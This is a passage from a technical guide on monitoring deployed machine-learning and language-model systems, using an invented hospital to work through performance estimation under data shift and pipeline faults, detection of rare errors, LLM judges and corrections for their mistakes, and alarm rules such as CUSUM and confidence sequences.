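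*Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) presents a method that allows the outcome and a few inputs to change together, which is a weaker assumption. Testing any of these assumptions requires true labels. Once the outcomes arrive, the hospital can compare each week's estimate with the measured sensitivity, and a persistent gap would suggest concept drift or an unnoticed fault. Even a few labels that arrive quickly help. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use them to correct estimates from unlabelled cases.

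### Population change or pipeline fault

An estimator can also be inaccurate because the recorded inputs are false. Leest and colleagues tested this with the music-streaming service described earlier. They simulated a real fall in listening by including more inactive users, and a failed match by setting the activity of a random half of users to zero. They then compared importance weighting with optimal transport. Optimal transport pairs each new case with a similar labelled case, minimising the total distance between pairs, and gives the new case the same label.

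The table shows the average error in the estimated F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1:

| What changed | Assume no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Users' behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Failed match | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Importance weighting estimates accuracy almost exactly when users' behaviour changes, because inactive users still cancel as often as inactive users did before. When the match fails, many of the new zeros belong to active users, but importance weighting still gives extra weight to past users who really had stopped listening. Optimal transport works when a fault changes the records but not the outcomes. When users really do become inactive, it gives them the labels of people who were more likely to stay.

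When both changes happened together, each method did worse than assuming no change. A team that applied either method without knowing the cause could have made an already mediocre estimate worse.

Their combined method treats the two causes separately:

1. Engineers record how the pipeline produced each input, for example whether a match succeeded, how old a table was, or which version of the code ran. The team compares these records with those of the reference period to identify faults.
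2. The team reproduces each fault in the labelled reference data. If the software now fails to find the age of 60% of users and fills in 33, the team does the same to 60% of the old cases. If a table is a week late, it gives the old cases the values from a week earlier.
3. It reweights the old cases to match the current population, using only inputs that the faults have not affected.
4. It runs the model on the altered old cases and compares the predictions with the known outcomes, using the weights.

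The result is an estimate of how the model performs on today's population with today's faults. Reproducing a late table requires a database that keeps old values.

Leest and colleagues tried this on 12 public datasets and three with a time order: subscriptions, taxi trips and loans. They added missing values, delays and changed conversions, such as a wrong currency unit. These are some of the average errors in the estimated F1 score, in percentage points:

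| Data and fault | Assume no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport | Combined method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 public datasets, missing values | 4.8 | 4.0 | 12.2 | 2.6 |
| Subscriptions, missing values | 11.2 | 9.9 | 15.7 | 6.8 |
| Subscriptions, delayed table | 11.4 | 17.0 | 16.2 | 8.5 |
| Loans, missing values | 2.9 | 3.5 | 4.2 | 3.4 |

The combined method usually had the smallest error, but for the loans, assuming no change was slightly better. An average error of 7 or 8 points for the subscriptions is still large. If the hospital's sensitivity estimates were equally uncertain, the hospital could not reliably tell a sensitivity of 80% from its 75% warning level, but it could probably recognise a fall to 60% two weeks before the labels arrived.

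### What a repair would gain

The same method can help engineers decide what to fix first. The team estimates performance twice, once with all the current faults and once with a single fault removed:

gain from a repair = performance without that fault − performance now

The estimates of accuracy with and without a repair both use the current population and keep the other faults in place, because the benefit of a repair can depend on them. Suppose a hospital estimates that its model's sensitivity is 68% now, and would be 76% with only the laboratory feed repaired or 69% with only a ward's location codes repaired. It should repair the laboratory feed first, even if the location codes are wrong for far more patients.

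Reweighting to the current population reduced the average error in the estimated gain for every combination of dataset, type of fault and measure. For missing values in the subscription data, for example, the error in the F1 gain fell from 2.4 to 1.6 points. Assuming no gain from the repair gave an error of 3.3 points.

Leest and colleagues also followed the subscription model over 12 simulated weeks, during which five faults came and went and labels took 37 days to arrive. In week 6, the software failed to find many users' profiles, but fixing this would have helped little, and correcting a changed list of payment methods would have helped most. In week 9, the best repair was to correct the currency units. The combined method identified this repair but underestimated its benefit. The same calculation on the old population gave an estimate of slight harm.

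These results come from favourable conditions, because the researchers created the faults themselves and mostly assumed that the team had identified them correctly. When they hid some of four simultaneous faults, the estimates got worse, but identifying even one was enough to beat importance weighting on every dataset and measure. They did not test the method with a wrongly identified fault or in a company's live system, where a fault can pass through many more steps before it reaches the model.

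The method also shares the limit of all label-free estimates. In week 8 of the simulation, the model's performance dropped sharply, and the combined estimate did not show it. The drop came from the original data, not from an added fault. The share of users who cancelled had nearly doubled in a week, and Leest and colleagues could not establish why. A real team would have learned of the drop only when the labels arrived, more than a month later.

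## Finding rare serious errors in individual decisions

An average can stay almost constant while a system makes a few grave mistakes. Suppose the invented hospital's drug assistant answers 300 questions a day, and 95% of its answers are acceptable. A fault then makes it state ten times the right dose in 1 of every 1,000 answers, which lowers the acceptable share to 94.9%. Nobody would notice that fall, because the standard error of a week's figure is about 0.5 percentage points. Yet about two nurses a week would read a dangerous dose. To find errors like this, the team has to look at individual answers.

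### How many cases to check

If a share p of all cases contains the error, a randomly chosen case is free of it with probability 1 − p, and n such cases are all free of it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of seeing at least one error is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

| Share of cases with the error | 50 cases | 300 cases | 1,000 cases | 3,000 cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 39% | 95% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
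| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 26% | 63% | 95% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5% | 3% | 10% | 26% |

A reviewer who reads 50 random answers will probably miss the wrong dose. The hospital would need to read 3,000 answers, or ten days' worth, to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

The formula also shows how little a clean sample proves. If reviewers find no error in n cases, the upper 95% limit on the error rate is the value of p at which a clean sample would have only a 5% chance:

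(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the limit is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. After 300 answers with no errors, the error rate could still be 1%, or three bad answers a day.

The rule works for any event that has not yet occurred. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) applied it to an automated quality check on an assistant that takes food and drink orders. The check caught none of the 23 defects that human review had confirmed, so its true detection rate could be as high as 3/23, or 13%.

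Both formulas hold only if the team picks cases at random and reviewers recognise every error. If reviewers recognise only two thirds of errors, the limit after 300 clean answers rises to 1.5%. Random selection matters because errors cluster. If the system gives the wrong dose for only one drug, 300 answers from a ward that never uses that drug will not reveal the error.

### Rules and consistency checks

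A program can check every case, so a rule avoids the sampling problem for any error that somebody can describe in advance. The hospital might start with these:

- Every input to a score carries the same patient identifier as the score.
- No stated dose exceeds the maximum in the current leaflet.
- Identical inputs give the same score, apart from rounding.
- A score does not leap from low to high and back within an hour.

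Kang, Raghavan and colleagues (2020) generalized such rules in *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models*. A model assertion is a function that takes a model's inputs and outputs and returns a score for the severity of a suspected error. They wrote six assertions for four tasks. For example, a car in street video should not briefly disappear and reappear. A self-driving car's camera and laser scanner should detect the same objects. A heart-rhythm classifier should not switch to another diagnosis and back within 30 seconds, because European guidelines require at least 30 seconds of signal for that diagnosis.

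Each rule took at most 60 lines of code. Kang and colleagues checked 50 random flagged cases per rule by hand, and the model's output was wrong in 88–100% of them. In the street video, the rules also caught errors at around the 94th percentile of the model's confidence, which a monitor that looks for uncertain predictions would have missed.

These percentages measure precision, and a rule can have perfect precision while missing most errors. The rule about vanishing cars, for example, cannot flag a car that the model never detects. The television footage in the study also came from segments that its suppliers already knew were problematic, which makes high precision easier to reach.

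Later work applies rules to agents. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) copied correct runs by agents that read medical records and order drugs and tests, then put one error into each copy, such as the wrong patient or a tenfold dose. The benchmark's own grader, which checks answers and orders, accepted all 38 runs from which Ghafouri had removed a required blood test. A stricter program also checked whether the agent had looked up the relevant test and whether the values it reported matched the record. Together with language-model graders, this program detected 97% of the injected errors. But its rules cover nearly the same errors that Ghafouri injected, so it would probably do worse on errors that nobody had thought of.

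A lookup alone can answer some questions. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) compares language models with a search of a record that lists which clauses later documents have replaced. The search flags exactly the clauses marked as replaced, so it misses any replacement that nobody entered. The hospital's check for outdated leaflets has the same weakness.

Programmers also tend to write rules for a few familiar properties. *An empirical study of testing machine learning in the wild* (Openja, Khomh and colleagues, 2023) examined the tests in 11 open-source projects and found 17 tested properties. Only 20–30% of these came up often, including consistency, correctness and efficiency. So it makes sense for pharmacists and nurses to write the hospital's list, and for engineers to turn it into code.

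### Disagreement between models

If two models give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, at least one is wrong. A hospital that has replaced a paper-based score with a model can look for such disagreements without buying anything. It can compute the old score for every patient and review the patients whom the old score flags but the model does not.

Agreement is much weaker evidence, because models tend to make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked language models which of two answers was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from different companies, were each right in 91–93% of cases, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Suppose two models each err in 8% of cases. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.64% of cases. At 7.7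 times that rate, both would be wrong in 4.9%, so comparing their answers would miss about 60% of each model's errors.

Hossain and colleagues express this loss as an effective number of judges. For n judges whose errors have an average correlation ρ:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Ten judges built from smaller open-weight models had a correlation of 0.206, so they were equivalent to 10 / 2.85, or about 3.5, independent judges. Adding five of these weaker judges to six leading models raised the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8, because weak and strong models shared few errors. The mixed group's vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three models from different companies. But for finding errors, a weaker model that makes different errors may be more useful than a second strong one, if the team can review the extra disagreements.

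Confident errors are a particular problem because other models can make the same ones. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a specialised grading model made 84 confident errors, and in 73 of them the median verdict of three language models was the same wrong answer.

### Searching for weak slices

The hospital set limits for a few slices it chose in advance. A program can instead search every combination of, say, 30 wards, 4 age groups and day or night admission to find where the model misses deteriorations most often. That makes 240 slices. With 2,920 deteriorations a year, each slice has about 12 on average.

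With so few cases, the slice with the highest miss rate is often worst only by chance. If the model misses 20% of deteriorations everywhere, a slice with 10 deteriorations still has a 3.3% chance of 5 or more misses, so about 8 of 240 such slices would look this bad. A slice with 24 misses in 60 deteriorations has a lower miss rate, 40% compared with 50%, but is much stronger evidence that the model does worse there, because chance alone would produce 24 or more misses in only about one in 3,300 slices of that size.

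A simple safeguard against slices that look bad by chance is to search one half of the year's cases and test the few worst slices on the other half. If a slice is bad in both halves, somebody who knows the ward should try to explain it. Slice search needs labels, so it finds old weaknesses better than new ones, and it can only find slices defined by fields in the log. If the model fails for patients who don't speak the nurses' language, and nobody records language, the search will miss that failure.

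For language models, the useful slices may be defined by the structure of a conversation. In the ordering assistant that Zhang and colleagues studied, many defects depended on something from several turns earlier. For example, a customer asked for the price of a coffee, asked two questions about caffeine, and then told the assistant to confirm the order. The assistant could fail to identify which order the customer meant, an error that grouping conversations by drink would not have revealed.

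### Expert review of sampled cases

Suppose the hospital's doctors can review 50 charts of unflagged patients a day. At ten minutes each, that takes more than eight hours. The model leaves 180 patients unflagged, of whom 1.6 are missed deteriorations. If the doctors recognise every miss, 50 random reviews find

50 × 1.6 / 180 = 0.44 a day

The misses are not spread evenly, because patients just below the threshold are at higher risk than the rest. Suppose the 60 highest-scoring unflagged patients hold 1.2 of the 1.6 misses. With 40 reviews among these 60 and 10 among the other 120, the doctors find

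40 × 1.2 / 60 + 10 × 0.4 / 120 = 0.80 + 0.03 = 0.83 a day

That is almost twice as many for the same work. If the doctors used all 50 reviews on the top 60, they would find 1.0 a day, but they would never see a patient who was bleeding internally and whom the model had rated as safe. The hospital may learn most from those misses.

Weighted sampling distorts the raw count. Over 30 days the doctors would find about 25 misses in 1,500 reviews, a rate of 1.7%, although the true rate among unflagged patients is 0.9%. To correct this, the team divides each miss by the chance that its chart had of being chosen. A chart in the top group had a 40/60 chance, so each miss there counts as 1.5. A chart in the other group had a 10/120 chance, so each miss there counts as 12:

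24 × 1.5 + 1 × 12 = 48 misses in 30 days

48 / 5,400 = 0.9%

This estimate is right on average, provided that every chart had some chance of selection and the log contains that chance. In a single month, however, it depends heavily on how many misses the doctors happen to find in the second group. If they find two instead of one, the estimate rises from 48 to 60.

| Daily reviews | Misses found per day | Standard error of the 30-day total (true value 48) |
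| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 at random | 0.44 | 11 |
| 40 in the top 60, 10 in the rest | 0.83 | 12 |
| 27 in the top 60, 23 in the rest | 0.62 | 10 |
| 50 in the top 60 | 1.00 | No estimate possible |

The split that finds many misses is slightly worse than random sampling for estimating how many there are. A hospital that wants to learn from individual cases should probably choose 40 and 10, and one that mainly needs a reliable rate should choose a split closer to 27 and 23.

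Experts miss errors too. Zhang and colleagues had two annotators independently read the same 80 conversations. One found defects in 15 and the other in 9, with 8 in common. If the two overlooked defects independently, the likely number of conversations with defects is 15 × 9 / 8, or about 17. Some defects are hard for everybody to see, so the true number may well be higher. Having two doctors read the same tenth of the hospital's sampled charts would give a similar rough estimate of how many errors the reviewers miss.

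### Automated graders

An automated grader, often called an LLM judge, is a language model that reads another system's output and reports whether it is acceptable. The review *Artificial Authority* describes a grader that scored summaries of medical records in 22 seconds each, compared with around 10 minutes for physicians. Its scores agreed well with the physicians' scores (intraclass correlation 0.818, where 1 is perfect agreement). *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* reports that a grader's results were close to physicians' for answers to patients' questions about surgery, but cautions that graders may be less reliable on safety-sensitive judgements.

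A grader that agrees well with human reviewers on overall quality may still be bad at picking out rare dangerous answers. In *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026), a grader rated 44% of 120 clinical answers unsafe, while the majority of human reviewers rated only 8 (6.7%) unsafe. The grader caught all 8, but it also flagged about 45 answers that the reviewers considered safe. In a further test, it caught all 7 unsafe answers. That result is still compatible with a miss rate of up to 35%, because a grader with that miss rate would catch seven in a row 5% of the time.

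A large part of the problem is what the grader gets to see. Ghafouri gave six open-weight models the same runs with different amounts of information. In this table, discrimination is the share of faulty runs that the graders flagged minus the share of their correct counterparts that they flagged, so 0 means that they could not tell the two apart:

| What the grader sees | Correct runs flagged | Discrimination, error leaves the answer unchanged | Discrimination, error changes the answer |
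| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Task and final answer | 54% | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| Also the agent's actions | 39% | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| Also the data it received from the record | 7% | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| Also the agent's reasoning | 6% | 0.81 | 0.59 |

Data from the medical record had the largest effect on false flags. Adding the agent's reasoning made the graders worse at noticing wrongly reported values, perhaps because a plausible explanation is persuasive. MedGemma, a model tuned for medicine, did worse than the general model of the same size and was the only model to miss potentially dangerous overdoses.

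Even the best of these results are weak for rare errors. If 1 run in 200 is unsafe, a grader that catches 88% of the unsafe runs and flags 7% of the others will raise about 16 false flags for each unsafe run it catches.

In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) found the same dependence on evidence in other kinds of text. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty items flagged and the share of sound items left alone, so chance is 0.5. Three graders whose prices differed 10- to 17-fold scored 0.57–0.59 without the source text and 0.78–0.80 with it. The cheapest way to improve the hospital's grader is therefore probably to give it the leaflet. It may not need the whole document, because in one experiment the most relevant 11% of the source was enough to find 98% of the errors found with the full text.

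Omissions remain difficult to detect even with the source. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) removed, added or altered one fact at a time in clinical notes. They tested eight grader designs, all with access to the consultation transcript. When a fact had been added or altered, the graders scored the flawed note below the correct one in 79–94% of pairs. For removed facts, the figure was 50–63%, where chance is 50%.

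The grader did better when asked to list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. One version of this caught 24.6% of notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of complete ones. Another caught 36.9%, with 6.2% false flags. Both still missed most notes with omissions. Fox and colleagues work for a company, but *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Graders found most of the false findings that the researchers had inserted, but undercounted missing findings whenever there was more than one. If the hospital's assistant leaves out a warning about blood thinners, a grader that only looks for mistakes may well pass the answer, so a rule that requires the warning would be safer.

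A grader's findings also have to reach somebody. In 220 conversations with the ordering assistant, the grader noted a suspected bug in 125. Of these notes, 114 described problems with the cart or with confirming the order. The grader's form had no category for such problems, so the grader filed 113 of the notes under "brand voice". The automatic check that could fail a conversation did not use these ratings, and it failed none of the conversations. Zhang and colleagues studied their own company's system with generated conversations, so the proportions may not apply elsewhere, but any team can look at whether its form lacks a needed category and whether its automatic check uses the grader's ratings.

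### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

The share of answers that a grader flags is not the error rate. If the true rate is π, the flagged share is

flagged = π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for π gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

π = (flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Take a grader with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity that flags 1.5% of the drug assistant's answers:

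π = (0.015 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.005 / 0.89 = 0.56%

About 56 of every 10,000 answers are wrong. The grader flags 51 of these and misses 5, but it also flags 99 correct answers. Two thirds of its 150 flags are therefore false, even though it flags only 1% of correct answers.

The corrected figure is fragile when errors are rare. If the specificity is really 98.5%, the estimate is zero. If it is 99.5%, the estimate is 1.1%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a variance formula that includes this uncertainty. Written for an error rate, with n graded answers and with m₀ correct and m₁ wrong answers that experts have checked, it becomes

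variance = [flagged × (1 − flagged) / n + (1 − π)² × specificity × (1 − specificity) / m₀ + π² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) / m₁] / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)²

With n = 10,000, m₀ = 500 and m₁ = 50, the standard error is 0.52 percentage points, almost as large as the estimate. More than 90% of the variance comes from uncertainty in the specificity. Increasing m₀ to 5,000 would cut the standard error to 0.21 points but would require 4,500 more expert reviews. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, about 200 expert-checked answers are enough for an interval 10 points wide. That may be precise enough for average accuracy, but not for an error rate below 1%.

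For rare errors, it is better to have experts check every flag. They read 150 flagged answers and confirm about 51 errors. Dividing by the sensitivity of 0.9 gives an estimate of about 56 errors in total. This estimate does not depend on the uncertain specificity, and the standard error falls below 0.1 percentage points. If the sensitivity is really 80%, the estimated error rate rises only to 0.63%. When there are too many flags to read in a day, reviewers can start with those for the errors the hospital ranks as most harmful.

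Both methods need estimates of the grader's sensitivity and specificity that hold for the answers being graded. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when the mix of answers changes, provided the grader's mistakes depend only on whether an answer is right. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a case where this assumption failed badly. One grader marked two models' answers to the same biology questions, and its sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, the denominator in the correction, was 0.18 for one model and 0.53 for the other. In one comparison, applying a single correction to both models gave a confident but wrong result about which was better. The hospital should therefore measure its grader's sensitivity and specificity again before using it on a candidate model.

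*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction to 65,704 pairs of comments on scientific papers, using a sensitivity of 61/70 and a specificity of 91/94. It describes applying these rates to pairs of human comments as plausible but untested. A grader with that specificity would wrongly flag about 3% of correct answers, which is too many to estimate an error rate of 0.5% from the flags alone.

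The correction is useless if the grader flags nothing. In the example above, it would then give an error rate of −1.1%. The ordering assistant's automatic check flagged none of the 100 conversations in a batch where reviewers had confirmed 23 defects. Only an independent sample of the passed cases can reveal defects that the check missed.

### Reports from users and those affected

Nurses and patients often know things that the log does not contain, and outsiders are sometimes the first to notice a failure. The hospital can put a report button next to each score and answer. The button sends the log entry with the comment, so nobody has to reconstruct the case. Families never see the screen, so they need another way to report errors, such as a telephone number on the ward.

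People mostly report errors they can see. A nurse will complain about a needless alert or an absurd dose, but when the system misses a patient's deterioration, there is no alert to complain about. She may also trust a wrong dose that looks reasonable. A rejected borrower rarely knows that the bank's model used somebody else's debts. The number of reports is therefore a poor measure of the error rate, and it can fall because staff have given up reporting.

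A single error report is most useful as the start of a search for similar errors. Suppose a nurse reports that the assistant gave the adult dose for a child. A pharmacist describes the error, an engineer writes a rule that compares the patient's age in the question with the age group in the quoted passage, and the program applies the rule to all 27,000 answers logged in the last 90 days. Within minutes, it finds 14 more such errors. The pharmacist can then check whether any of those children received the wrong dose, and the program keeps applying the rule to new answers.

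## Setting alarms and responding to them

The hypothetical hospital now has dozens of numbers to watch, such as the age of inputs, weekly sensitivity and the share of answers a grader flags. It still has to decide which values should make someone stop work and investigate, and what that person should do.

### Why daily checks against a fixed threshold mislead

As with the weekly input tests, 40 tests at the 5% level produce about two false alarms when nothing is wrong. If the hospital runs them every day, they produce about 730 false alarms a year. If the measures are independent, 87% of days have at least one.

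Even with a single measure, repeated testing raises the chance of a false alarm. Over 30 independent daily tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 79%. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated the case where each day's figure includes all earlier data. They computed a standard lower bound on an average, designed to be wrong 10% of the time. The bound met that target when they checked it once, at a sample size fixed in advance, but when they recomputed it as data arrived, the share of runs in which it had been wrong at some point quickly rose above 10%.

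The Bonferroni correction helps little here. Checking 40 measures on each of 365 days makes 14,600 tests, so each test has a significance level of 0.0000034. If a day has 8 deteriorations and sensitivity is still 80%, the chance of 7 or more misses is far above that level, so the test would raise an alarm only if the model missed all 8.

People who get too many alarms stop reading them. *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (Shankar and Garcia, 2024) reports interviews with engineers who run machine-learning systems. One engineer said that about 90% of alerts needed no immediate action, and could remember only one in years that was worth getting up for at night. At another company, new engineers used to panic during their first two turns on call, so they now shadow a colleague until they know the usual patterns. *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022),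 an earlier report that shares quotations with this study, describes false alarms as the most commonly discussed problem with monitoring.

One of the companies was building a model to hide the types of alerts that engineers had rarely acted on. If engineers had ignored a type of alert because they were overloaded, the model would learn to hide it even when it mattered. Experienced engineers preferred to look through the alerts themselves, because they can learn something about the system even from a false one. A hospital could put most deviations on a list that somebody reads each morning, and page the person on call only when there is something for that person to do.

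### False alarms and delay

A higher alarm threshold gives fewer false alarms but delays the detection of a real failure. The hospital can work out the false-alarm rate and the delay from its weekly count of missed deteriorations. With 56 deteriorations a week and a model sensitivity of 80%, it expects 11.2 misses a week.

| Alarm when a week has at least | Average time between false alarms | Average weeks to detect a fall to 70% | Average weeks to detect a fall to 60% |
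| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 misses | 3 months | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 19 misses | 2 years | 3.3 | 1.2 |
| 22 misses | 27 years | 11 | 1.7 |

These figures exclude the 14-day label delay. All three thresholds detect a fall to 60% quickly, so the choice of threshold matters mainly for detecting smaller falls. The choice also depends on how many such monitors the hospital runs. With 40 monitors, the lowest threshold gives about three false alarms a week and the middle one about one every two or three weeks.

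Teams often have no such calculation to work from. One of Shankar and Garcia's interviewees said that nobody knew where to set the thresholds, and that this was harder than building the alert software. A team can check a proposed threshold against past failures before relying on it.

### A rule that a team can check every day

Podkopaev and Ramdas give a rule whose false-alarm rate stays under control however often the team looks. It uses the running risk, which is the average expected loss on live cases since monitoring began. The loss can be any measure between 0 and 1, such as 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. The rule has five steps:

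1. Measure the average loss on n labelled reference cases.
2. Add an allowance for chance. This gives an upper bound on the reference risk, which is wrong with probability at most δ₁.
3. Add a tolerance, the increase in risk that the team is willing to accept.
4. As labels arrive, compute a lower bound on the running risk. This has to be a special kind of bound, called a confidence sequence, which holds at every point in time at once except with probability δ₂.
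5. Raise an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus the tolerance.

If the running risk never exceeds the reference risk by more than the tolerance, the chance that the rule ever raises an alarm is at most δ₁ + δ₂, however long the monitor runs. With a suitable confidence sequence, the bound also holds when the data keeps changing, as long as the cases are independent.

Take a model that was wrong in 200 of 2,000 reference cases, an observed error of 10%. The team accepts a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm and gives half of it, 2.5%, to each bound. The simplest formula for the allowance is Hoeffding's:

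√(ln(1/δ₁) / 2n) = √(ln 40 / 4,000) = 0.030

With a tolerance of 5 percentage points, the threshold is

10% + 3% + 5% = 18%

The live error rate can exceed 18% without an alarm, because the alarm requires its lower bound to exceed 18%. For a constant error rate, the lower bound from the paper's simplest confidence sequence is about 6 points below the observed average after 1,000 cases. An ordinary bound that the team could check only once would be about 4 points below it, so allowing daily checks lowers the bound by about 2 points. If the error rate rose to 25% as soon as monitoring began, the alarm would typically come after about 700 labelled cases. Bounds that account for the variance of the losses are tighter, and they gave earlier alarms in the paper's simulations.

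The rule also avoids raising alarms over changes that do little harm. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a small network to read handwritten digits, then distorted the images and set a tolerance of 10 points. Only moving the digit within the image consistently raised an alarm, although this distortion arguably gives people the least trouble. In a test with photographs, only the thickest of three levels of artificial fog was consistently harmful. A test for any change in the inputs would probably have raised many more alarms.

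### Failures that come late

The running average reacts slowly when a model fails after a long good period. Suppose the model above has an error rate that jumps to 40%. If this happens at the start, the lower bound passes 18% after roughly 50 cases. If it happens after 20,000 cases at 10%, the average itself needs another 7,300 cases to reach 18%:

(2,000 + 0.4 × 7,300) / (20,000 + 7,300) = 18%

The lower bound needs even more. The rule is designed to test the average since the start, but a hospital wants to know how the model is doing now.

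A simple remedy is to use only recent cases, such as those from the last four weeks. A short window reacts quickly to large failures but is too noisy to detect small ones, while a long window can detect small failures but reacts slowly. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) uses ADWIN, among other methods, to detect changes. ADWIN adjusts the window's length automatically, shortening it when two parts of the window differ significantly.

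CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, adds up the excess over an acceptable level and never goes below zero:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + misses in week t − k)

The hospital could set k to 14, the number of misses at its warning level of 75% sensitivity, and raise an alarm when S reaches 8. In an ordinary week the model misses about 11 patients, so S usually stays at or near zero and a good year earns no credit against a later failure. In this invented example, sensitivity falls to about 60% in week 53:

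| Week | Misses | CUSUM | Miss rate, last four weeks | Miss rate since the start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 51 | 12 | 0 | 20.5% | 20.0% |
| 52 | 10 | 0 | 20.1% | 20.0% |
| 53 | 22 | 8 | 25.0% | 20.4% |
| 54 | 24 | 18 | 30.4% | 20.8% |
| 55 | 21 | 25 | 34.4% | 21.1% |

CUSUM raises an alarm in week 53. The four-week rate passes 28%, three standard errors above normal, in week 54. The rate since the start has hardly changed by week 55.

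CUSUM is most useful for detecting smaller falls, because it adds up several mildly bad weeks. With these settings, it gives a false alarm about every six years and detects a fall to 70% in about three and a half weeks. A plain limit of 20 misses a week gives a false alarm every four years and takes almost five weeks to detect the same fall. However, CUSUM is poor at detecting falls that leave sensitivity above the level used to set k. At 76% sensitivity, the average week has 13.4 misses and S tends to return to zero.

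Podkopaev and Ramdas describe adapting their rule to late failures by starting a new test at every time step and raising an alarm when any test does. The guarantee then covers the average time to a false alarm, which is at least 1/δ steps if each test has an error level of δ. A hospital that starts a test every day at δ = 1% can therefore be sure only that this average is at least 100 days. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) describes another method, which a team can limit to harmful changes. It detects larger increases in loss sooner.

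### Adding machine-made labels to a few true ones

All of these rules need labels, and true ones are often scarce. Prediction-powered risk monitoring, which Zhang, Cai and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, lets another model label the remaining cases and corrects for its mistakes. In its simplest form, the estimate is

estimated risk = risk by machine labels on unchecked cases + (risk by true labels − risk by machine labels on checked cases)

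The part in brackets is the correction term. Suppose a grader marks 8% of the drug assistant's 2,000 unchecked answers in a week as wrong. Pharmacists check another 100 answers. They find 6 wrong, while the grader marks 9 of the same 100 as wrong. The estimate is

8% + (6% − 9%) = 5%

The pharmacists' labels alone would give 6%. The combined estimate varies less from week to week if the grader makes similar mistakes in both groups and its labels closely follow the true ones. The method can use earlier data to set how much weight the machine labels get.

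The corrected estimate is right on average, no matter how bad the labelling model is. The method feeds it into the same alarm rule, with the same limit on the chance of ever raising a false alarm. The guarantee requires the checked cases to come from the same population as the unchecked ones. Using labels that arrive early, or that staff collect only for suspicious cases, would violate this requirement.

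In the experiments, each time step brought one true label and 15 unlabelled cases. The monitored image classifier received increasingly noisy pictures, and its average error passed the limit at step 600. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 760, and a method using only true labels did so at about step 800. A method without true labels raised no alarm in the period studied. When the classifier's own confidence replaced the separate labelling model, the alarms came at about steps 760 and 790.

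In a test on a small language model that answered questions, harder questions began at step 200 and the average error passed the limit at step 280. The alarm came at about step 500, compared with 530 for true labels alone. Better labelling models gave earlier alarms. With GPT-4.1 as the labelling model and a learned weight, the alarm came at step 450 on average.

Machine labels shortened the delay between crossing the limit and raising the alarm by about 20% in the first image test and 12% in the main language test, and by about a third with the best labelling model. These gains are useful but modest, and the team still needs hundreds of true labels. Unless stated otherwise, the experiments also allowed a 25% chance of ever raising a false alarm, so a hospital that wanted 5% would have to wait longer. Machine labels can even slow the alarm, because the corrected estimate can fall below 0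 or rise above 1, and this wider range loosens the bound. The method saves time only if the machine labels reduce the variance enough to make up for the looser bound. It also monitors the average since the start, so it too reacts slowly to late failures.

### Confirming an alarm

Naveed and colleagues found that people still do much of the investigation and response. The person on call therefore needs a fixed sequence of steps, particularly at night.

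In the fault described in the discussion of input tests, the laboratory feed replaces 4 of the 12 high lactate results each day with a normal value. Sensitivity falls to 55%, and the model misses 3.6 patients a day instead of 1.6. CUSUM will probably raise an alarm 21 days after the fault begins, when the first week's labels are complete. By then the model will have missed about 42 more patients than usual.

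The person on call first checks whether the alarm is real. The monitor's data may be wrong, for example because a new billing code has changed which patients count as having deteriorated. A good test is to have a doctor read ten of the missed patients' charts and judge whether the patients really got worse and whether their scores make sense given the recorded readings.

Confirmation takes time, so the hospital should decide beforehand whether to act before it has finished. At the 70% sensitivity assumed earlier, the old paper-based score would miss 2.4 patients a day. If the alarm is real, switching to paper saves 1.2 patients a day. If it is false, switching costs 0.8. With p as the probability that the alarm is real, switching at once is better when

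1.2p > 0.8(1 − p), or p > 40%

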